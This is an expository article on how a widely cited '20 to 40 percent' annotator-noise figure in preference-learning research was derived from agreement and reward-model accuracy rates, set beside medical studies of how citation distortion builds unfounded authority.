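# How unverified figures for annotator noise spread through preference-learning research

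## What would it mean for a preference label to be wrong?

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or a model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. These recorded choices are called preference labels, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the model so that it produces more text like the preferred responses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on preference labels.

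Researchers in this field often write that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy, or they build an error rate of 10 percent into their algorithms. These figures are not necessarily the share of labels that are wrong, because at least five different quantities are called noise in this literature, and they can take very different values on the same data. To interpret a published figure, a reader needs to know which quantity somebody measured and which quantity the paper reported.

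### From one comparison to a trained model

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators per pair, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, beginning with style. The other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the pair as an example of annotators disagreeing about how long a response should be.

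The annotators are often paid contractors, though for some datasets a language model chooses the preferred response. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and gave them four to nine responses to rank at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine ranked responses yield 36 preference labels. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer had wanted.

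Most training methods then assume that every response has a hidden score and that annotators tend to choose the response with the higher one. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $A$ to response $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

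Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the hidden scores of the two responses, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

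Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers estimate them. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and training adjusts it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the labels directly, by minimising

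$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(w_i) - g(l_i)\big]\Big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The loss $L$ is an average over the $N$ labels. In the $i$-th pair, the annotator chose response $w_i$ (the winner) over $l_i$ (the loser). $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training produces response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability under a frozen starting copy, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made $y$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. If the label favours the short necklace response, a training step makes the short response more likely and the long one less likely, relative to the starting copy.

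This loss treats every label as correct. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair pushes the model harder the more strongly the model's current implied scores contradict the label. This is useful when the label is right, but a wrong label pushes hardest when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

### Five quantities that go by the name of noise

Suppose an annotator called Ana chose the 53-word response. Her label could count as noise in any of these ways:

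1. The flip rate is the share of preference labels that point the opposite way from a stated standard of truth. Ana's label adds to it if the standard is a jeweller's verdict and the jeweller chose the long response.
2. The disagreement rate is the probability that two annotators give different labels to the same pair. Ana chose the short response and Ben chose the long one.
3. Model mismatch is the share of labels that differ from the ranking of a reward model, or of an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better of two responses). Ana chose the short response and the reward model gives the long one a higher score.
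4. The flagged share is the proportion of pairs that an automatic error detector marks as suspect. Most labels on similar pairs favour the longer response, so the software marks Ana's.
5. Inconsistency over time is the share of repeated judgments on which one annotator departs from their own earlier choice. Ana sees the pair again three days later and picks the long response.

Part of this division appears in Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes as its starting point. The book separates accuracy, reproducibility and stability, which correspond respectively to the flip rate, the disagreement rate and inconsistency over time. Model mismatch and the flagged share compare annotators with a machine.

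Different measures of label noise are easy to confuse. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), the source of the 20 to 40 percent figure, defines noisy preferences as ones that disagree with the ground truth, for example with the preferences of domain experts. A noise rate under this definition is a flip rate, but the paper's table of noise rates combines figures for human annotators, AI judges and reward models.

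Ouyang and colleagues report two similar figures for InstructGPT that measure different things. Their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and their reward models predicted the contractors' choices with 72.4 percent accuracy. The remaining 27 percent or so is disagreement between contractors in the first case and prediction error in the second, which may only mean that the reward models learned badly. Neither is the share of wrong labels. When two annotators disagree about a pair that has a right answer, one of them is correct, and when they agree, both may be mistaken. Estimating an error rate from agreement therefore requires a further assumption about how annotators err.

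When a model disagrees with a label, the label can be right and the model wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from 87 people on responses to their own ChatGPT queries. Some of the responses drew on stored personal information about the user. An LLM judge matched the users' choices 59.6 percent of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models averaged 58.8 percent. Each response was meant to serve the user who judged it, so it would be odd to call the remaining choices, roughly 40 percent, label noise.

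Those users also changed some of their own answers. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 judgments after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and chose the same side 51 times. That is a test-retest agreement of 68 percent, with a margin of roughly 11 points either way, not counting the added uncertainty from having only ten people. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". Some of the 24 changed answers may have moved only to "about the same", which the scale also offered.

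A flagged pair is even further from a proven mistake. Cleanlab, a widely used detector, implements a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described for ordinary classification in *Confident Learning* (2019). A classifier predicts the label of each example, having not seen that example in training. For each class, the method computes the classifier's average confidence in that class over the examples labeled with it. It then flags an example if the predicted probability of some other class reaches that class's average. The method assumes that every example has a hidden true label and that the error rate depends only on the class. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five preference datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and reported the flagged share as an estimated noise ratio, which ranged from 1.44 to 47.77 percent. This ratio counts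 conflicts between a classifier and the labels, and either could be wrong. Even on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a misalignment between the errors that this method picks out and the errors that people recognise.

### What could serve as the truth

A flip rate has no meaning without a standard for which label is correct. The clearest standard is an answer that anyone can check. Another MultiPref prompt reads "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", which means 27 minus 7. If one response gives 20 and the other gives 21, a label preferring the second is plainly wrong. Most prompts don't have an answer that can be checked this way. Text generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, while questions to answer from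 a supplied text made up 2.6 percent.

In simulations, the experimenter can define which label is correct. Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, ran some experiments with an artificial annotator that always chose the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. For text, Gao and colleagues trained a large "gold" reward model and counted a label as noisy if it contradicted that model's scores. Researchers can then measure the flip rate exactly. But the gold model had itself learned from human preference labels, so it carries over any errors in them.

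Expert verdicts are the natural standard for medical and legal questions, but experts also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers judging summaries agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Expertise also doesn't settle the necklace question, because a jeweller knows about metals but not about the person who will wear it.

The most common substitute for a known correct label is a majority vote. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a process in which the most frequent label becomes the ground truth and the rest are discarded. With four annotators, a three-to-one split makes the minority label wrong by definition, and a two-two split produces no ground truth. A flip rate against the majority therefore measures disagreement between annotators. Agreement can also be high for bad reasons. Kraus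 and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that trained its annotators to agree on categories of television violence and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A label on a question of taste may be neither right nor wrong. Kraus and Kroll arrange annotation tasks on a scale, from counting how often a name occurs in a document to judgments that draw on a person's own background and beliefs, and they argue that items at the subjective end have no single correct label. The necklace pair sits near that end, as do many others. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and recorded the likely causes, often several per pair. Wordiness played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in a response, which one annotator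 may miss and another may catch, played a part in 14 and 24 percent. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and unclear prompts. Identifying the causes also took judgment, and the researchers who did it reached a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Labels on subjective questions can still be invalid. Kraus and Kroll insist that such data contain slips of attention and misread instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and doubt that some labels express a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, one annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real opinion to report. Those labels carry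 no information, but they don't contradict a true label, because none exists. Where a preference is weak and shifts with context, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it may make sense to record it as a proportion, say 75 percent for one response. No single label for such a pair can then be wrong, because the truth is a probability.

In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose between responses probabilistically, so a label can be wrong in two senses. If the hidden scores of two responses differ by 0.5, the model predicts that annotators will choose the better one 62 percent of the time, so 38 percent of labels favour the worse one even when no annotator makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues count all of those labels as noisy because they contradict the hidden score. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts none of them. It treats the choice that the model generates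 as the annotator's true intention, and uses "flip" only for a later corruption, such as a distraction that leads the annotator to record the opposite. If such corruption affects one label in ten, about 40 percent of the labels on this pair favour the worse response. Researchers could therefore correctly report a noise rate of either 40 percent or 10 percent for the same data, depending on their definition.

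### How errors spread over pairs

Even with a truth and a definition fixed, a single error rate doesn't show which pairs are more likely to be mislabeled. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability. At a rate of 10 percent, one label in ten would be wrong both on the arithmetic prompt and on a pair of nearly identical poems.

Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a flip depends on the pair. Xu and colleagues, for instance, let it vary with the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between their implied scores. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) regard instance-dependent noise as the more realistic case because people mislabel difficult or ambiguous items more often than easy ones.

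An average flip rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across pairs. A rate of 20 percent could mean a 20 percent chance of a flip on every pair, or 2 percent on the half of the dataset where one response is clearly better and 38 percent on the half where the responses are close. In the second case, most of the wrong labels are on pairs where the choice mattered least.

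## Where does the figure of 20 to 40 percent come from?

In the abstract of their April 2024 paper, Gao, Alon and Metzler write that 20 to 40 percent of the preference pairs used to align language models are noisy. They support this figure with a table of noise rates compiled from other people's papers, not with their own measurements. To get these rates, they subtracted published percentages from 100. Each percentage was either the rate at which two judges agreed or the rate at which a model predicted human choices.

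The entries below go back to three publications. In *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared people's votes with one another and with the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested whether Google's PaLM 2 could replace human annotators. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, contains accuracy figures for GPT-4 and for Meta's own reward models.

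| Noise rate in Gao and colleagues' table | Whose judgments differed | Agreement or accuracy in the source | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–37 | Two human labelers, MT-Bench | 81% without ties, 63% with ties | 479 and 721 votes |
| 15–34 | GPT-4 and a human labeler, MT-Bench | 85% without ties, 66% with ties | 859 and 1,343 votes |
| 22–36 | GPT-4 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 87% without ties, 64% with ties | 1,944 and 3,066 votes |
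| 22 | PaLM 2 and an annotator, summaries | 78.0% | 3,000 to 4,000 pairs |
| 30.9 | PaLM 2 and an annotator, helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 3,000 to 4,000 pairs |
| 27.9 | PaLM 2 and an annotator, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 3,000 to 4,000 pairs |
| 41.4 and 41.9 | GPT-4 and Meta's annotators, helpfulness and safety | 58.6% and 58.1% | 1,000 pairs from each batch of labels |
| 36.8 and 35.5 | Meta's reward models and its annotators, helpfulness and safety | 63.2% and 64.5% | the same pairs |

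These numbers run from 15 to about 42 percent, so 20 to 40 percent is a reasonable rounding. But they come from different judges, tasks and ways of counting, so the width of the range gives little indication of how uncertain any one measurement is.

### When two people vote on the same answers

The entry of 19 to 37 percent is based on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to compare chatbots. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Labelers saw two answers without the models' names and voted for one or for a tie.

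Gao and colleagues attribute these votes to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues describe 58 "expert-level" labelers, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, whom they consider more skilled than average crowd workers. They paid $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Labelers could skip up to five questions they weren't confident about, and could look at a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. A graduate student is unlikely to be an expert in all eight of the benchmark's categories, which range from coding to roleplay. Still, a reader who takes the entry for the error rate of careless crowd work will expect better annotators to lower it, even though these labelers were already better than average crowd workers.

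On the opening questions, two labelers agreed 63 percent of the time with ties included and 81 percent without them, which gives the noise rates of 37 and 19 percent. Random voting would have produced agreement of 33 and 50 percent. Corrected for chance with a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, the labelers' agreement is about 0.45 and 0.62. The follow-up questions, which Gao and colleagues did not use, would have given noise rates of 33 and 18 percent.

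The vote counts show why the two ends of the range lie so far apart. If each count is a number of compared pairs of votes, then

$$721 \times 0.37 \approx 267, \qquad 479 \times 0.19 \approx 91, \qquad 267 - 91 = 176.$$

Two labelers differed in about 267 of the 721 comparisons, or 37 percent. They picked opposite answers in about 91 of these, which is only 13 percent of all comparisons. In the other 176, about two-thirds of the disagreements, one labeler picked an answer and the other declared a tie. A tie doesn't favor the wrong answer, and a dataset that stores only a winner and a loser can't record it.

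Dropping the ties, however, makes agreement look too high if the figure is meant to describe training data. Meta's annotators, for instance, had to choose a response even when they were unsure. If the MT-Bench labelers had faced the same rule and settled their ties by tossing a coin, half of the 176 mixed comparisons would have become opposite choices, as would half of the roughly 66 comparisons in which both labelers declared a tie. Opposite choices would then total about 212 of 721, or 29 percent.

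The result also depends on whether one compares a labeler with another labeler or with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, although two of the three voters are in the majority. When the researchers compared individual labelers with the majority vote on each question, agreement rose to 90 percent without ties and 81 percent with them. Somebody who treated the majority as correct could have reported a noise rate of 10 to 19 percent from the study's votes. That would slightly understate the noise, since each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

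How often annotators disagree also depends on which models they compare. Choosing between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B is usually easy, while choosing between two similar chatbots is more a matter of taste. Zheng and colleagues did not publish this breakdown for pairs of people, but GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones. Developers often collect labels on pairs of responses from variants of a single model, where disagreement may well exceed the MT-Bench figure.

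One part of the study comes closer to measuring whether votes were mistaken. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed GPT-4's explanation, described only as a judgment that disagreed with theirs, and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. That leaves 41 percent in which they accepted the opposing judgment as reasonable but kept their own, and it's hard to say that one side was right and the other wrong in those cases. The 34 percent are more likely to be mistakes, but a confident explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct answer, and labelers who had agreed with GPT-4 weren't shown an opposing explanation.

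### When the other judge is GPT-4

The entry of 15 to 34 percent comes from the same questions and labelers, with GPT-4 in place of the second person. Gao and colleagues list it under "Constitutional AI", an Anthropic training method in which a model revises its own answers and an AI evaluator, guided by written principles, chooses between pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, treats Constitutional AI as one influential example of learning from AI feedback. The GPT-4 judge in MT-Bench followed a general instruction to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and Zheng and colleagues trained no assistant on its verdicts. Gao and colleagues probably used the name loosely for any kind of AI feedback, but readers who take it literally will attribute to Anthropic's method an error rate that nobody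 had measured on Anthropic's labels.

The upper end of this entry reflects the judging procedure as well as ties. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, because it tends to favour whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie, which counts as a disagreement with any labeler who picked a winner. In a separate test on pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap only 65 percent of the time. By the arithmetic used above, GPT-4 and the labelers differed in about 457 of 1,343 comparisons but picked opposite answers in about 129, just under 10 percent of the total.

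GPT-4 also appears less noisy than the humans, at 15 percent against 19. If these were error rates, a 2023 language model would have been a more reliable annotator than a graduate student. The example of the three voters suggests another explanation. A judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three people, but only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees. A judge with conventional opinions can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, without being right more often.

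The same publication does contain a small test on questions with known answers, where a wrong verdict is an error in the strict sense. On ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. One question was how much a man had paid for ten books. GPT-4 reached the right total, $280, when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, it listed the correct prices for each group of books but added them up to $295 and declared the answer of $295 correct. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem beforehand and put its solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials on a type of question that was difficult for GPT-4 can't represent preference labels in general, but the failure rates of 70 and 15 percent show that the judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular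 kind of prompt.

The entry of 22 to 36 percent comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. These votes are the clearest example of crowd votes in this material, though the users were unpaid. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of them and had GPT-4 judge the same conversations. GPT-4 agreed with the users 64 percent of the time when ties were included, which matches the entry's upper figure of 36 percent disagreement. Without ties, agreement was 87 percent, so disagreement was 13 percent, not 22.

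None of the agreement results for Chatbot Arena in the current version of the paper gives a figure of 22 percent. An earlier version may have had other numbers, or Gao and colleagues may have made a copying error, since the PaLM 2 results on summaries also give 22. Correcting the entry to 13 to 36 lowers the bottom of the whole table's range to 13 percent. The entry couldn't have measured disagreement between people in any case, because the researchers compared each user's vote only with machine judges. The user who asked the question is arguably the best authority on which answer served them, so a mismatch may be evidence of error by GPT-4 more than of noise in the vote.

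### When a model supplies the training labels

The PaLM 2 entries fit Gao and colleagues' claim better in one respect, because Lee and colleagues did go on to train models on such labels. They took pairs of responses that already had a human label, asked PaLM 2 which response was better, and counted how often the two choices matched. The noise rate in Gao and colleagues' table is the remainder,

$$\text{noise rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}[a_i = h_i],$$

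where $D$ is the number of pairs, $a_i$ is PaLM 2's choice on the $i$-th pair, $h_i$ is the human's choice, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. One can swap $a_i$ and $h_i$ without changing the result, so the formula doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

Even if the human labels were always correct, the result would depend on the model and the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts on the summaries, and agreement with the same kind of human labels ranged from 69.8 to 78.0 percent. Gao and colleagues' entries correspond to the best prompt for each task. Model size mattered more than the prompt. The largest version of PaLM 2 reached 78.0 percent agreement on summaries, the next largest 73.8 and the smallest 62.7, so the noise rate would be 22, 26 or 37 percent depending on which version was used. These rates cover nearly the whole range from 20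 to 40 percent, even though the human annotators' work did not change.

The figure for summaries also comes from a favourable selection. Lee and colleagues kept only summaries for which the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which removed many of the pairs on which a second judge would probably disagree. For comparison, they cite an estimate from *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) that people agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time on this dataset. The selection may explain why PaLM 2's 78 percent is slightly above the human range.

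The measured mismatches also differ from what the reward model learned from. PaLM 2 produced a probability for each response, for example 0.6 and 0.4, and Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on those probabilities. They rounded them to a winner and a loser only to measure agreement. A label of 0.51 against 0.49 counts as a full mismatch if the human preferred the other response, although it gives the reward model almost no information about which response to favour.

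Comparing the trained models helps check whether the mismatches did any damage. Lee and colleagues trained one model on PaLM 2's labels and another on the human labels, and asked people to compare each with a baseline model that had learned from neither. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 71 percent of the time and the model trained on human labels 73 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the two were compared directly, people preferred each equally often. For harmless dialogue, people rated 88 percent of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels and 76 percent from the model trained on human labels.

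Random errors can partly cancel out over a large dataset, which might explain a draw but doesn't easily explain why labels that departed from human choices 27.9 percent of the time led to the more harmless model. A simpler explanation is that some of PaLM 2's departures were improvements, or at least served harmlessness better than the human choices did. But Lee and colleagues also trained two models on AI labels of differing quality, and people preferred the one whose labels matched human choices more closely, so agreement with people evidently has some value. The researchers caution that comparing two models isn't enough to settle the matter.

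### When a reward model predicts the label

The highest entries come from Meta. Its annotators wrote a prompt, received two responses from different variants of the model in development, and had to choose one. They also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and used the last rating if they were unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and held back 1,000 from each batch to test its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

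GPT-4 served only as a point of reference in these tests. It was told to "Choose the best answer between A and B" and matched the annotators on 58.6 percent of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1 percent of the safety pairs. Gao and colleagues list the remainders, 41.4 and 41.9 percent, as noise in AI judgments. But the annotators had worked from Meta's guidelines, with separate instructions for safety, and GPT-4's prompt included none of this guidance. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from GPT-4 and the annotators using different criteria. The pairs also differed from those in MT-Bench, where GPT-4 appeared to have a noise rate of 15 percent. In Meta's data, both responses came from the company's own model variants, and an unsure annotator could not declare a tie.

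Gao and colleagues also derive noise rates from the accuracy of Meta's reward models, by subtracting it from 100 percent. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2 percent of the helpfulness labels and the safety model 64.5 percent of the safety labels, which gives noise rates of 36.8 and 35.5 percent. The same subtraction produces the table's entries for SLiC-HF (a training method from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), for *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) and for the UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023).

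If that quantity were the noise in the labels, it would be the same whichever model one tested. *Llama 2* reports results for five models on a single set of safety labels:

| Model | Accuracy on Meta's safety labels | "Noise rate" by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety reward model | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Open Assistant reward model | 53.4% | 46.6% |
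| SteamSHP-XL | 43.8% | 56.2% |

This method puts the label noise at 35 percent or 56 percent, depending on the reward model, and the higher figure would mean that Meta's annotators were wrong more often than right. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained on other data, wasn't suited to the task. The accuracy of Meta's own models was still rising with more data and larger networks when Meta published the report, so the models caused at least part of the remaining error.

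The averages also don't show that mismatches were more common when the annotator saw little difference between the responses. The safety model agreed with 94.3 percent of the safety labels on pairs where the annotator had called one response significantly better, but with only 55.3 percent, barely above chance, on pairs marked negligibly better or unsure. The helpfulness model's agreement fell from 80.7 to 54.7 percent over the same range. Meta attributes the decline to annotators' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar responses, and reports that annotators also agreed with one another more often on distinct pairs. An entry of 35.5 percent thus averages mismatch rates ranging from about 6 percent on the most distinct pairs to 45 percent on the most similar.

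Meta did apply one standard of correctness to its safety data. It excluded every example in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that the safer response ought to be the better one. The share of labels that failed this check would have been a flip rate, though only for one kind of mistake and based on a rule that some people would dispute. A reward model's accuracy can't replace that figure because it measures agreement with the annotators' labels, so even a model that always identified the better response would lose accuracy wherever an annotator had made a mistake, and a model would gain accuracy by learning the annotators' habitual mistakes.

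A reward model's mistakes do count as noise in the training signal during reinforcement learning, because the language model learns from all of the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. A developer has good reason to worry about that, but the remedy is a better reward model, and replacing the annotators might not help.

### Which truth the entries use

Gao and colleagues measure noise against a gold reward model in their own experiments, but none of the entries traced here does. Their written definition also allows a domain expert's preference as the standard. The comparison of GPT-4 with the MT-Bench labelers comes closest to that, if graduate students count as domain experts. GPT-4's labels would then have a flip rate of 15 percent, excluding ties. But the expert is whichever labeler happened to vote on the question, and a second expert would have contradicted the first in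 19 percent of cases. The entry for human votes fits the definition even less, because it compares experts with each other and has no rule for deciding whose preference is the ground truth.

The phrase "used in alignment" also needs correcting. Zheng and colleagues gathered the MT-Bench votes to evaluate finished chatbots, and Meta collected GPT-4's choices only as a comparison for its own reward models. PaLM 2's labels on summaries and dialogue and the judgments of Meta's reward models come closest to fitting the phrase. Models made both sets of judgments, so the mismatch rates don't measure how often human annotators err.

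The table does show that two judges of the same pair often disagree. Three groups, working with different people, prompts and models, all found disagreement rates of more than a few percent. Anyone who buys a single label for each pair should expect that a second competent judge would reverse a good number of them. For MT-Bench the estimate is 19 percent when both judges have a preference, and perhaps 29 percent when both must choose. "20 to 40 percent" would be a fair but rough summary of how often judges, human or artificial, disagree. Converting that into a share of wrong labels requires an assumption about how judges err, and Gao and colleagues' table doesn't include one. Their experimental results don't depend on the table, because they chose the noise rates themselves and measured the effect on a model. But the table was meant to show that noise rates of this size occur in practice,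 and disagreement rates alone can't show that.

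## What has research on citations found about how unfounded claims gain authority?

A weakly supported figure in one abstract has little effect unless other researchers repeat it. The most detailed study of how repetition can make such a claim look established comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim across the medical literature by mapping which papers each statement of it cited.

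### How a claim about muscle disease became accepted

The claim is that in people with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, which injures them. β amyloid is a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

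Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed index and found 766 English-language papers that might mention the claim. Of these, 242 discussed β amyloid, or the molecules the body makes it from, in connection with the disease. Greenberg recorded what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support. He found 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. He also sorted the papers into those with experimental data on the claim, reviews, experiments on animals or cultured cells, and everything else. A colleague checked his records for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with data.

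Four of the papers with data supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. Six others weakened or contradicted the claim. For three of these six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, while a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones, which Greenberg calls citation bias. The bias extended to the laboratory's own work. One of its papers reported that immune cells produce β amyloid in all inflammatory muscle diseases. The group never cited that result, although it cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

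Greenberg considers the supportive papers technically weak because they didn't count the affected fibres and their reagents could not distinguish β amyloid from its precursor. That is one specialist's assessment, but it makes it less likely that researchers ignored the six papers because of their quality. In a simulation, Greenberg then added the missing references to critical data wherever a paper had made the supportive claim. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, as measured by the same kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

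The claim also spread through papers that had no data on it, a process Greenberg calls amplification. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007. Supportive citation paths, in which one paper cites another that cites a third and so on, grew 777-fold to 220,553, while the critical view had only 28. These path counts exaggerate the difference, because paths multiply even when everyone cites honestly. If ten papers cite a review that cites four data papers, there are 14 citations but 40 paths from the ten papers to the data. Better evidence is that four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent of all paths, compared with 8 percent for four papers picked at random. Anyone who relied on those reviews would have seen the supportive data but rarely the other data.

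### How citing a paper can change its content

Greenberg uses the term invention for citations that create a fact the cited papers don't contain. In citation diversion, an author cites a real finding but changes its meaning. One laboratory had found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

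In citation transmutation, a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact because papers cite it as fact. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits appear before the muscle fibres develop cavities. Some version of this claim about timing appeared in 27 papers, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those were what Greenberg calls dead-end citations, because they led to papers that contained no statement about the timing.

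Gao and colleagues come close to citation diversion when they present published agreement and accuracy figures as noise rates. Citation diversion doesn't require intent to mislead, and Greenberg accepts that invention can result from negligence.

Greenberg also found these distortions in grant proposals. He requested 27 that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, received nine, and found citation bias or some form of invention in eight. He suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view because they see an advantage in doing so, regardless of their own evidence. Negative results are at a disadvantage in such a cascade because they leave little more to write about.

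Greenberg studied only one claim and did not test experimentally whether it was true. His study shows that citations can build authority around contested evidence, but not how often this happens. Classifying citations as supportive or critical also requires interpretation, so another reader might have classified some differently.

### When the missing part is a qualification

A claim based on real data can also become misleading when later authors leave out its conditions. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about hospital patients. Among 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. The letter did not cover people who take opioids for months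 at home.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article described it. Of these articles, 439 (72 percent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin came onto the market in 1995. One article, quoted by CBS News, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", a stronger claim than any in the letter.

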